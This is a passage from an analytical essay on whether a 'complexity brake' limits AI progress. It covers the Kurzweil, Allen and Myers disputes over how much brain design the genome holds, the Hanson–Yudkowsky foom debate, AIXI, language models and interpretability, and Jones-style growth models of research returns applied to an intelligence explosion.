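Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. He began *Kurzweil responds* (2011) by complaining that Allen appears not to have read the 2005 book whose title Allen's essay parodies. In reply to the point that discovery is irregular, he argued that individual projects are unpredictable but the overall price and capacity of information technology follow a smooth curve. He compared this to a gas, which obeys precise laws as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, research pressure produces the next.

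The analogy works for something like the price of computing, where small improvements from thousands of projects average out, but it works badly for a theory that may depend on a few large ideas. There is also no agreed curve of progress to extend. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), the biologist P. Z. Myers complains that Kurzweil never established how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) adds that Kurzweil's goal, to reverse-engineer the brain's "basic functions", is so vague that one could claim to have met it at any point, perhaps even now. A theory of cognition has to meet a stricter standard, because somebody must be able to use it to design a better mind.

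Kurzweil's approach differs from the five-step argument. In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he denies proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wants scientists to learn in detail how each type of neuron works, find out how the brain's functional modules connect, and use the results to guide the design of AI. He therefore accepts that progress requires understanding the brain, but disputes how much there is to understand.

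### How much design the genome can hold

Kurzweil's best-known argument is that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, which also contains the design of the rest of the body. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, he wrote, the whole design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He concluded that most of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeating the same patterns.

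The larger figure is easy to check. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, or four and a half bytes. A list of every connection's target would therefore take about 450 trillion bytes, and recording the connections' strengths would take more.

The figures for the genome come from a 2010 news report quoted by Myers in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. The genome has three billion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. Each pair can take four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of six billion bits. Kurzweil gave this as about 800 million bytes, though the exact figure is 750 million. He thought compression could reduce it to about 50 million bytes, and assigned half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, that is a million lines of code. According to the report, the neuroscientist Terrence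 Sejnowski agreed that about a million lines might be enough.

| What one would store | Size in bytes | Times smaller than the list of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Target of every connection | 450 trillion | 1 |
| Genome, uncompressed | 750 million | 600,000 |
| Genome, as Kurzweil compressed it | 50 million | 9 million |
| The brain's share, on his estimate | 25 million | 18 million |

The compressed figure looks too low, because reducing 800 million bytes to 50 million would leave an eighth of a bit for each base pair. Repeated sequences make up roughly half of the human genome, but mutation has made the copies differ, and lossless compression has to preserve the differences. Even deleting half of the genome would leave 375 million bytes. Kurzweil's 50 million is more believable as a guess at how much of the genome does anything useful. His argument does not need the compression, because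 even the uncompressed genome is 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

*Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* (2012) independently finds the same gap, with about 10⁹ bits for the genome and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ for the brain. The gap seems paradoxical because an organism should be at least as complex as any of its organs. The paper proposes that the two numbers measure different things, with the genome's corresponding to the control of cell chemistry and the brain's to the memory held in its network of neurons.

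### What development adds

Myers rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as a set of molecular tools, with regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings. A brain forms as billions of cells signal to one another, and each cell's behaviour depends on its neighbours and its history. Myers called development the program and the genome only the data it uses.

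Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding. Myers attacked the idea of working out a brain from its DNA sequence, and Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed this. Skepticblog separates that idea, which both men reject, from the question of whether the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be. On the second question, Myers maintained that one cannot treat the information in a seed as a limit on a process that keeps adding more. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip would not tell anyone how much information it takes to make the operating systems and games that run on it.

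Information theory gives a way to judge this. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces a complete description of it. For a brain, a rough upper limit is

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(machinery) + K(surroundings) + c

Here "machinery" means the fertilised egg and the laws of physics and chemistry. "Surroundings" means everything that reaches the brain from outside, and chance events during growth. The small constant c is for combining the parts. Kurzweil treats the machinery as negligible and leaves out the surroundings. Myers's objection succeeds if either one contributes a great deal to the design.

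Signals between cells can turn a small description into a very intricate structure, but if they follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of nature, they add nothing to the length of the shortest program. The egg might add something, though Myers doesn't identify anything in it that could hold hundreds of millions of bytes of design information. The surroundings certainly add a lot, since an adult brain contains decades of learning. The exact wiring of any brain also depends heavily on chance.

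The chip analogy is right about this learned content, because programmers supply a chip's software from outside. Kurzweil conceded this but replied that AI systems can learn too. The analogy fails for the features that human brains share wherever people grow up. No individual's experience can explain those features, so they must come from the genome, the egg, or regularities that every human environment shares. Kurzweil therefore has the stronger argument on whether a limit exists for this common design.

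The limit is a much weaker objection to the complexity brake than Kurzweil thought, because a short description can be very hard to find. The key to a modern cipher is often only 32 bytes long, yet nobody could find it by trying every possibility. Allen and Greaves were concerned with how much effort discovery takes, which the size of the genome does not measure.

Myers's examples from biochemistry are good evidence on this point. One is RHEB, a brain protein only 184 amino acids long, which he estimated Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. To learn what RHEB does, biologists had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effects on others. They found that it switches on one group of proteins, switches off another, and helps control how cells multiply. Myers listed predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence as an unsolved first step. Programs such as AlphaFold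 have since become good at this, but the shape does not fully explain what the protein does in a living cell.

Emulated scientists would face the same difficulty if they tried to understand the brain through its genes. A scan of an adult brain captures the result of development but not the process. They would need growing tissue to observe the process, and tissue would grow no faster however fast the scientists think.

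### Repeated circuits and working models

Kurzweil's second reason for thinking the brain is simpler than it looks was that its structure repeats. In the passage Myers quoted, Kurzweil described a module of four types of neurons that repeats about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region involved in skills such as catching a ball, and a more complicated module for recognising patterns that repeats about a billion times in the cortex. If the brain's 86 billion neurons were divided among that many modules, each would have fewer than eight on average, so either the modules are tiny or the counts are very rough.

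If circuits repeat, scientists can study one and apply the result to the rest. Kurzweil's example was the artificial pancreas. Engineers work out how an insulin-producing cell responds to blood sugar and then model what a large group of these cells would do, without simulating every part of each cell.

The pancreas is an easier case than the brain, partly because engineers knew what it does for blood sugar and could measure whether a device did the same. Nobody can say as clearly what a piece of cortex contributes to reasoning, and working that out is a large part of what a theory of cognition would have to do. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* also warns against treating the cerebellum as a guide to the complexity of the cerebrum, the larger part of the brain that includes the cortex.

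Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said their differences matter. He argued that each pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that a model of Kurzweil's own brain built from identical modules would not work. This is a strong point about emulating a particular person, since the scan has to capture whatever makes that brain different. But a theory of cognition can leave out most of these details if it explains how they arise, just as a geologist can understand how rivers form valleys without a map of every valley.

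The evidence on evolution is mixed, but it favours Kurzweil on general intelligence. *How the Brain Works* (2019), a guide from the Centre for Educational Neuroscience (CEN), explains that DNA holds more detailed instructions for parts of the brain that have kept the same function for longer, because trial and error has had more time to fit them to their jobs. Evolution is therefore most likely to have refined the older structures individually. Much of human reasoning relies on a cortex that became greatly enlarged only recently, so repetition and learning probably explain more of it. Gros reaches a similar view because humans have too few genes to encode more than a few specific neural algorithms directly. He thinks a few hundred working principles might be enough for a basic understanding of the brain, with the rest of its complexity arising through self-organisation.

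A more radical objection is that the brain has no modules to study one at a time. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) argues that brains are "non-decomposable", meaning they have no natural divisions by structure or function. On this view, better mathematics would not help, because the obstacle lies in the brain itself. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) states that simplified models lose important details, while close study of small circuits does not show the state of the whole brain. A complete mathematical understanding may stay out of reach, so scientists concentrate on particular subsystems and functions.

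A theory of cognition would not have to be complete in that sense. Engineers design aircraft without an exact solution for turbulent air, and they did not wait for a full account of how birds fly. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses this point to answer arguments from the brain's complexity. A character in its dialogue lists ways flying machines differ from birds, including propellers instead of flapping and a diagram of the anatomy that may be too coarse. The list imitates common objections to comparing artificial neural networks with brains, and aeroplanes fly despite these differences. Allen and Greaves were right that copying the flight of a real bird takes detailed knowledge of the bird. Building something that flies took much less, but nobody knows whether intelligence also has a mechanism, like the wing, that people could build without detailed knowledge of the brain.

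### Whether a mind could understand itself

Gros considered a possibility that he called the complexity conundrum. Perhaps higher intelligence always requires a more complex brain or program, and the complexity a mind can understand is lower, at every level of intelligence, than the complexity of the system that supports it. This would be worse for the five-step argument than the complexity brake, because it would make the theory of cognition impossible to discover rather than just delay it.

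Gros called the question "handwaving" and treated the link between intelligence and complexity as a working hypothesis. He speculated that the conundrum might partly explain why neuroscientists have struggled to find the brain's overall working principles, and why AI researchers had made so little progress towards human-level systems by 2011. Slow progress is weak evidence for the conundrum, since progress would also be slow if the problem were merely hard. His estimate of a few hundred principles is also hard to reconcile with the conundrum, because people can learn that many.

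Gros thought that even if the conundrum is true, people could still create human-level AI, either by trial and error with evolutionary algorithms or by brute-force reverse engineering of the brain. Whole brain emulation fits the second description. He still concluded that the singularity would be "void", because the conundrum would presumably hold for more intelligent minds as well. This conclusion is too strong, because he gives no reason why trial and error should stop working one level higher if it can produce a human-level mind that nobody understands. The conundrum would block improvement by deliberate design but leave slower improvement by trial and error possible.

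The growth rates of U and C also matter, and Gros only assumes that U stays behind. Suppose a mind can understand half the complexity of its own architecture, and trial and error raises its intelligence in steps. If each step makes the architecture 10% more complex and raises what the mind can understand by 20%, U overtakes C after eight steps. If the two percentages are swapped, the gap widens forever. There is no evidence for either pair of numbers.

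A research group can also get around the limits of one person's understanding by dividing the work among its members. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the company that builds it has all the necessary knowledge among its staff and in its records. Kurzweil's million lines of code would fill 20,000 pages at 50 lines a page, which is far too much for one person to keep in mind, though large software projects are longer. Emulated scientists could divide such a description among thousands of specialists and test a proposed design by running it, even if none of them could understand all of it.

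This works if the limit is how much one mind can hold. If the theory instead depends on a concept that no human brain can form, more copies of human brains will not find it, just as a million mice would not discover arithmetic. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* ends close to this position, suggesting that a singularity would need "a much smarter breed of human".

If the work is divided, somebody also has to combine the results. The designers of an airliner's engine can tell the designers of its wing about thrust, weight and fuel without explaining every turbine blade. If the brain is like this, a specialist can summarise a circuit in a page for colleagues who study other circuits, and a few people can understand the summaries. If it is non-decomposable, every summary leaves out something that matters elsewhere, and whoever combines the results faces nearly the whole complexity again. A working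 emulation would show that a model can ignore the details below the level of cells, but it would not show which of these is true, because cognition might still depend on all the cells at once.

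## Whether intelligence rests on a compact algorithm

Intelligence may rest on a compact algorithm, a short set of principles that accounts for most of what a mind can do, or it may consist of many specialised parts, each suited to its own kind of problem. Addition can similarly rely on a short method or on many separate answers. A child who has learned the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add any two numbers. Without the rule, the child would have to memorise an answer for every pair, and the numbers below a million form a trillion pairs.

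The answer matters most for step 3 of the argument, the search for a theory of cognition. One team of emulated scientists could suddenly find a short theory and use it immediately. But if the mind consists of specialised parts, each discovery improves only one of them. If a thousand parts each account for an equal share of the time a task takes, doubling the speed of one shortens the task by 0.05%. A large workforce could study all the parts in parallel, but its gains would still come piecemeal, and somebody would have to check that a change to one part had not disrupted the others.

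Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and their posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky emphasized insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Hanson replied that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and asked how many insights AI would need and how often they occur. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone can find them in a reasonable time.

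### Evidence from the cortex and from apes

The cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick that looks much the same throughout, with similar types of cell arranged in up to six layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all its regions carry out the same basic operation, so that an area for vision differs from an area for hearing mainly in the signals it receives. Kurzweil's claim that the cortex repeats one module is a version of this idea.

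Similar structure alone is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, since the identical cells of a computer's memory can hold a chess program or a payroll. Experiments on newborn ferrets are more informative. Neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes into the pathway that normally carries sound, and the auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly than usual. Evolution had not prepared that region for sight, so much of its new organisation must have come from the signals themselves and from a way of learning that both regions share. This supports a common learning procedure, but it does not show that the resulting circuits are simple or alike.

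Some parts of the brain are clearly specialised. Damage to a small area of the temporal lobe can leave people unable to recognise faces, although they still recognise most objects. The hippocampus makes up only about half of one per cent of the brain, but people who lose it on both sides cannot form lasting memories of new events. In *sciam blog article*, a mailing list thread, a contributor argued that the cortex probably runs a relatively uniform algorithm, while genes wire some other parts in detail. Hanson answered that even if the simple parts fill most of the brain, the rest may take a long time to replace. The hippocampus gives his argument some support, because it shows that a part's size is a poor guide to its importance.

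Yudkowsky's main evidence is the short time that separates humans from apes. "Surprised by Brains", one of his posts in the debate, is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligent creature. The Skeptic supposes that brains might produce complex designs 50% faster than natural selection. The Believer expects them to be about a thousand times faster, because a brain can use abstraction, applying what it knows of a few designs to judge others it has never tried. The Skeptic then argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

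Chimpanzees are far less intelligent than humans, yet the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, perhaps 300,000 generations. That left little time for many intricate new circuits to evolve, so the changes in the human line were probably small compared with their effects.

This argument limits the size of the addition, but anyone designing a complete mind from a theory would also have to account for what apes already had, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Yudkowsky's own account of the change is not especially compact either. He guessed that one improvement led to another, a process he compared to falling up a flight of stairs. In his account, apes that could model their companions' minds became better at modelling their own, which helped make language possible, and language brought politics and a greater advantage to outwitting others.

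Hanson credits culture with much of the difference. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the research points to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear change of architecture, which gave humans language and the ability to accumulate knowledge. He adds that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains could change his mind. During the debate, he also pointed out that useful genes cannot easily cross between species. Chimpanzees could not copy the first humans' advantage, so even a modest one could grow into an enormous gap.

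Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because a creature needs a brain that can absorb it. As Yudkowsky noted, a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. A small change to the brain evidently made such understanding possible in humans, but it may have worked only because the rest of the brain was already there.

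### A short definition that is not a design

Computer scientists already have a short description of ideal intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a definition that he developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Environments with shorter programs count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

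The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every program that might be producing what it observes and discards those that contradict its observations so far. It weights the remaining programs, favoring shorter ones, and uses them to predict the rewards of each possible course of action. Then it takes the first step of the best course, observes the result and begins again. AIXI would learn chess, language and physics, although nothing in this procedure is specific to any of them.

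No computer can run it. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and there is no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an output. Limiting their length leaves a finite number, but still too many to test in practice. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of just 100 bits. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to test them all, and the agent might have to choose its next action in a tenth of a second.

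Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hutter explains that the perfect strategy is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. A programmer could write that in a few lines of code, but the search would take too long to be useful. Real chess programs search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest. An intelligent machine would need such shortcuts for the whole world. AIXI's definition leaves open whether a few general ones would be enough or whether each subject needs its own.

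AIXI therefore shows that an account of intelligence can be short without being the kind of theory of cognition that step 3 requires. Hutter's definition has been available since about 2000, but nobody has been able to build a broadly capable mind from it. A million emulated scientists would learn nothing from it that today's researchers don't already know.

The definition also implies a ceiling, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter thinks humans are probably far below it, although he cannot rule out that they are already close. An intelligence explosion could still make minds much more intelligent before they reached the ceiling.

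### Hanson's case for content and detail

Hanson thought that capable minds depend mainly on content. For him, content included facts, such as the capital of France, and anything else that helps a mind attend to the right things. He thought a baby inherits much of it as expectations about what patterns to look for, and gets more from parents and teachers. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

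His favourite example was Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules. Lenat concluded from that work that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge, and that architecture was overrated. Yudkowsky considered Cyc worthless. He proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would have almost nothing left, because its entries had meaning only for the people who read them.

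In another post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", Hanson compared minds to cities. According to an estimate he cites, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people had organised themselves on it. Nobody understands that organisation in depth. Hardly anyone worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and become rich enough to take over the world, because cities work well by getting many details right. Hanson thinks minds also have so many interdependent parts that nobody could know enough to redesign one from scratch.

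The history of technology gives him some support. In the AI Impacts interview, he says that the most cited papers in a field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and that the largest jumps in a record of the best locomotives since about 1800 make up only a small part of the total improvement. He concludes that innovation mostly consists of small steps. In *How Different AGI Software*, he invites those who think AI is an exception to collect data on software projects and show that gains in AI are larger and more general than elsewhere.

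This is a reasonable starting assumption, but the measures are indirect. Citations record how often scientists mention a paper, which may have little to do with how much it lets them do. A locomotive's speed also depends on its boiler, wheels and track, so one idea could hardly increase it sharply. And a pattern that holds for most innovations does not rule out a rare large one, which is all the compact-algorithm view requires.

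In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson compares two ways of creating human-level machines. Emulating a brain requires models that can replace its cells, while building AI by other means requires something that can replace the whole brain. Anyone who expects AI first must think that replacing the whole brain is easier, which Hanson doubts. Humans do a very wide range of tasks, so even if a simple system could handle each task, it might take a complex one to handle them all. Brain cells have a narrower job, and in the early stages of sight and hearing, where modellers have had some success, that job appears fairly simple.

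His comparison is a problem for the five-step argument. If a compact algorithm exists and is easy to find, human researchers will probably find it before anyone emulates a brain, and emulated scientists will arrive too late to matter. If there is no such algorithm, emulated scientists will have to work through the details. Emulation makes the greatest difference if the theory is too hard for the present number of scientists but within reach of a much larger workforce, and nothing about the brain guarantees that it is.

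The comparison with cities also has a weakness. New York grew into a complicated city through the fairly simple behaviour of people who moved there, traded and built in response to one another, without a planner working out the details. If minds can grow similarly, an engineer might need to know only the rule by which they grow.

### Software without a theory of cognition

Allen and Greaves rejected that possibility in 2011, arguing that more intelligent software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Yudkowsky had been nearly as doubtful in his 2008 post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". It lists ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, starting with buying a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it. He accepted that copying a brain or simulating evolution would eventually succeed,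 but he generally expected work without insight to be slow and frustrating.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was an early sign that such work could succeed. Its engineers gave it the rules of Go but no human games. Its neural network took a position as input and suggested moves, and a search then explored where those moves might lead. Because the search usually found better moves than the network's first suggestion, the program trained the network to predict the search's choice. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how the program reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. It had a simpler architecture than its predecessors and did not use the knowledge of Go that humans had accumulated over centuries.

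Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson, because the content that was supposed to be AI's bottleneck had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that programmers already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that one more did not show that a few would be enough for everything. Judged on AlphaGo Zero alone, Hanson had the stronger argument. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but a scientist cannot find out whether a drug works that way.

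Language models are much stronger evidence, because the same model can deal with law, poetry and computer code. Developers begin with a neural network of billions of adjustable numbers, set at random. The network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts every number slightly to make the correct word more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that pass a test.

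No one writes down the rules of grammar or a theory of reasoning at any stage of building a language model. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, fitted the same pattern as AlphaGo Zero. They combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power and beat many specialised programs, even on tasks they had not been specially trained for. By 2026 their successors could write substantial software and solve research-level problems in mathematics.

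These results do not clearly favor either side of the 2008 debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years later, reviews the two men's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. The table shows four of the disagreements the review covers.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Modern AI makes no use of it |
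| Which would come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | AI is far ahead |
| How much computing power would AI need? | A great deal | Perhaps no more than a 2008 desktop computer | Training takes enormous amounts |
| Would AI designs converge? | Yes, so improvements would spread | No, so they would stay local | One design, the transformer, dominates |

The third row is the most damaging to Yudkowsky. According to the review, the computing power that developers used to train AI systems doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, a 65,000-fold increase. Some commenters defended him even on this point. One argued that if somebody had sent the key research papers back to 2008, programmers could have made rapid progress on the computers of the day. Others disputed the last row, because developers usually train each new model afresh instead of transferring what an old one has learned.

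Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right about content. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do, by learning from an enormous body of human writing. But they learn it from raw text using a fairly simple architecture, which is close to what Hanson had called fantasy, and Lenat's hand-entered facts were unnecessary.

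The 2011 forecast has fared worse. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not soon explain cognition, but wrong to expect that capable software would require such an explanation first. That premise no longer holds as a general rule, though it might still hold for whatever separates current models from a mind that can do all of a scientist's work. Their larger claim, that the singularity is a very long way off, is still open.

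### Explaining the networks that people have trained

Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks produce their answers. They can examine, alter and rerun a network at will, much as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to do with an emulated brain.

Researchers can sometimes fully explain how a small network works. One group studied a network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The network represented each number as an angle and found the sum by combining rotations, much as a clock hand moves round a dial, though nobody had taught it that method. In large language models, researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts and trace part of the path to some answers. They cannot yet explain a whole model well enough to write a program by hand that does the same job.

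This gives the complexity brake some support. Engineers built these networks, which are easier to examine than any brain, yet explanations of how they work lag far behind their performance. The comparison is not entirely fair to emulated scientists, who would have more time than today's interpretability researchers and could be far more numerous. It still suggests that complete access to a brain would leave most of the work of step 3 to do.

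A short program can produce a model that is hard to understand, partly because the model is so much larger than the program. A basic program for training a language model can fit in a few thousand lines of code, while GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Someone can know every line of the training program and still have no idea why the model gave a particular answer. Kurzweil's argument from the genome has the same limitation, because even a short set of instructions for growing a brain would not explain how the adult brain works.

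### Two consequences for emulated researchers

A workforce of emulated scientists may not need a theory of cognition. They could look for better learning rules, train new minds with them and keep whichever performed best. The brake at step 3 would then slow progress much less, since nobody would have to complete that step. However, AI developers already work this way, so emulations would be joining an established search, and AI systems might be doing much of the work by the time they arrived.

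The same evidence makes a sudden leap at step 5 less likely. The simple learning rules are public, and the advances since 2012 have come largely from more computing power and data, along with many engineering improvements. A mind produced by such a rule has no special insight into its own workings. To redesign itself to be more intelligent, it would have to work with the same learned connections that its makers cannot explain. It could train a successor instead, but however clever it was, it would still need computers, data and time.

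These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns whether better minds can appear without a theory of intelligence, and the second concerns how quickly one better mind could follow another. An emulated scientist would be in much the same position as a trained network, because the scan would contain everything the original brain had learned but no explanation of it. Even if the scientist discovered the brain's learning rules, those rules would be more useful for creating a new mind than for rewriting the old one, and the new mind would still have to learn.

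## Research effort against rising difficulty

Whether emulated scientists could overcome the complexity brake depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research, and on how much harder research gets as the easy discoveries run out. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a simple model of innovation in general that includes both effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

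### The brake as an equation

In this model a field progresses at the rate

growth rate of A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level the field has reached, such as the efficiency of a piece of software. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year. S is the research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers. The constant c only sets the scale.

The parallel exponent, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. Shulman's equation for a project that copies its own engineers implicitly set λ to 1, so that twice the staff did twice the work. In practice λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time keeping each other informed. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast.

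The difficulty exponent, β, measures how strong the complexity brake is. Each time A doubles, the growth rate halves if β is 1 and falls by about a quarter if β is 0.4. The field gets no harder as it advances only if β is zero.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero, because A^(−β) is the only part of the right-hand side that changes. Now suppose progress also enlarges the workforce, so that S rises in proportion to A, perhaps because better software lets the same computers run more emulated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns ratio, r = λ/β, exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth still slows, though more gradually than with a fixed workforce.

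### A thousand times as many researchers

A field might grow by 10% a year, with A and S set to 1 at the start. If a project then multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand and λ is 0.5, growth becomes √1000, or about 32, times as fast. At that rate, A would double in less than three months. Growth after that depends on β and on whether the workforce keeps growing.

| | Workforce stays at 1,000 times the original | Workforce also grows in proportion to A |
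|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (r = 0.5) | Growth is back to 10% after 10 years, with A at 32 | Growth is back to 10% after 19 years, with A at 1,000 |
| β = 0.4 (r = 1.25) | Growth is back to 10% after 24 years, with A at 5,600 | Growth keeps accelerating, and A becomes infinite after 3.2 years |

In the top left-hand case, β is 1, so the two effects of A cancel and the field gains the same absolute amount every year, about 3.2. After ten years A reaches 32, where the extra difficulty has offset the whole advantage in growth rate. But the original researchers would have needed about 306 years to get that far.

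The factor of 32 applies at any level of difficulty, as long as the workforce is fixed. A discovery that would have taken the original field 300 years would take the larger one about ten, and one that would have taken 10,000 years would still take more than 300. The factor is very sensitive to λ. If λ were 0.2, a workforce a thousand times larger would be only four times as fast, and the 300-year discovery would take 75 years.

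Step 3 of the argument, the search for a theory of cognition, mostly fits this case. Learning how cognition works adds no researchers until somebody uses the knowledge to build better minds. A project could add emulations in the meantime by buying computers or making its software more efficient, but those gains would not come from the theory. The kind of feedback in the right-hand column applies mainly to step 5, where improved minds look for further improvements.

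### What infinite growth would mean

In the accelerating case, A is about 45 after one year, 22,000 after two and eight trillion after three, and it becomes infinite about two months later. Whether A ever becomes infinite depends on r, and the thousandfold workforce only makes it happen sooner. With the same exponents and the original workforce, A would become infinite after a hundred years, and the growth rate would rise only from 10% to 11% in the first ten.

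Nothing physical can become infinite. In the example, the workforce would also have to grow eight-trillion-fold in three years, which would exhaust any supply of computers. The equation must therefore stop holding before the predicted date, because λ falls, β rises or the workforce stops keeping up with A. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, the AI forecaster Tom Davidson makes the same point about software that improves itself. He expects returns to worsen before that date, so that doublings that had been speeding up start to slow down.

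In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population became infinite by 2026. As Thorstad recounts, population grew exponentially or faster for much of the century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, and there are now a little over eight billion people. Anyone who ignored the model because infinities are impossible would have missed a very large increase. An intelligence explosion could likewise end early and still leave minds far more capable than before, though the equation cannot predict where it would end.

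### How fast ideas get harder to find

The most influential measurements of rising difficulty are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, the same Charles Jones and colleagues. They treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. To find the number of researchers, they generally divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. They then divided growth by that number to find research productivity. They did this for several industries and products, for individual firms and for the whole American economy.

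Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace of doubling stayed roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) quotes their finding that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years. The United States therefore has to double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

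These figures look like strong evidence for the complexity brake, and they do show that β is above zero. They do not show that r is below 1. When a field grows steadily, the rise in S^λ must exactly offset the rise in A^β, and it follows that

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.7%, so r is roughly 5. In the economy as a whole, income per person grew by about 2% a year and research effort by about 5.3%, so r is about 0.4. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but r is above 1 for chips and below 1 for the economy.

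The threshold of 1 applies only if research effort rises in proportion to A. Doubling the transistors on a chip comes nowhere near doubling the research that people do, so an r of 5 does not mean that chips were close to an explosion. With r at 5, progress would accelerate without any outside increase in researchers or funding if each doubling of density added more than about 14% to research effort. The strength of this feedback matters as much as r and is harder to measure.

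### The dispute over the measurements

Alexey Guzey, a critic of how science is organised, disputes that anyone can draw such conclusions. He says "We don't really know" whether research productivity is falling. According to Guzey, much of the paper's contribution comes from three detailed case studies of narrow areas of research. Shkliarevsky reports Guzey's argument that evidence from selected industries cannot establish a trend for research in general. The economy-wide figure relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by more labour and more capital, which Guzey thinks nobody should use as a measure of innovation.

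His objection to total factor productivity is a good one, since a recession or a change in regulation can move it without any change in what scientists discover. The objection does not affect the figure for chips, where engineers can count the transistors. The count of researchers is less certain. An earlier version of the paper's abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, gave the increase as more than 25-fold instead of 18-fold. With the larger number, r would still be well above 4, so the correction makes little difference here.

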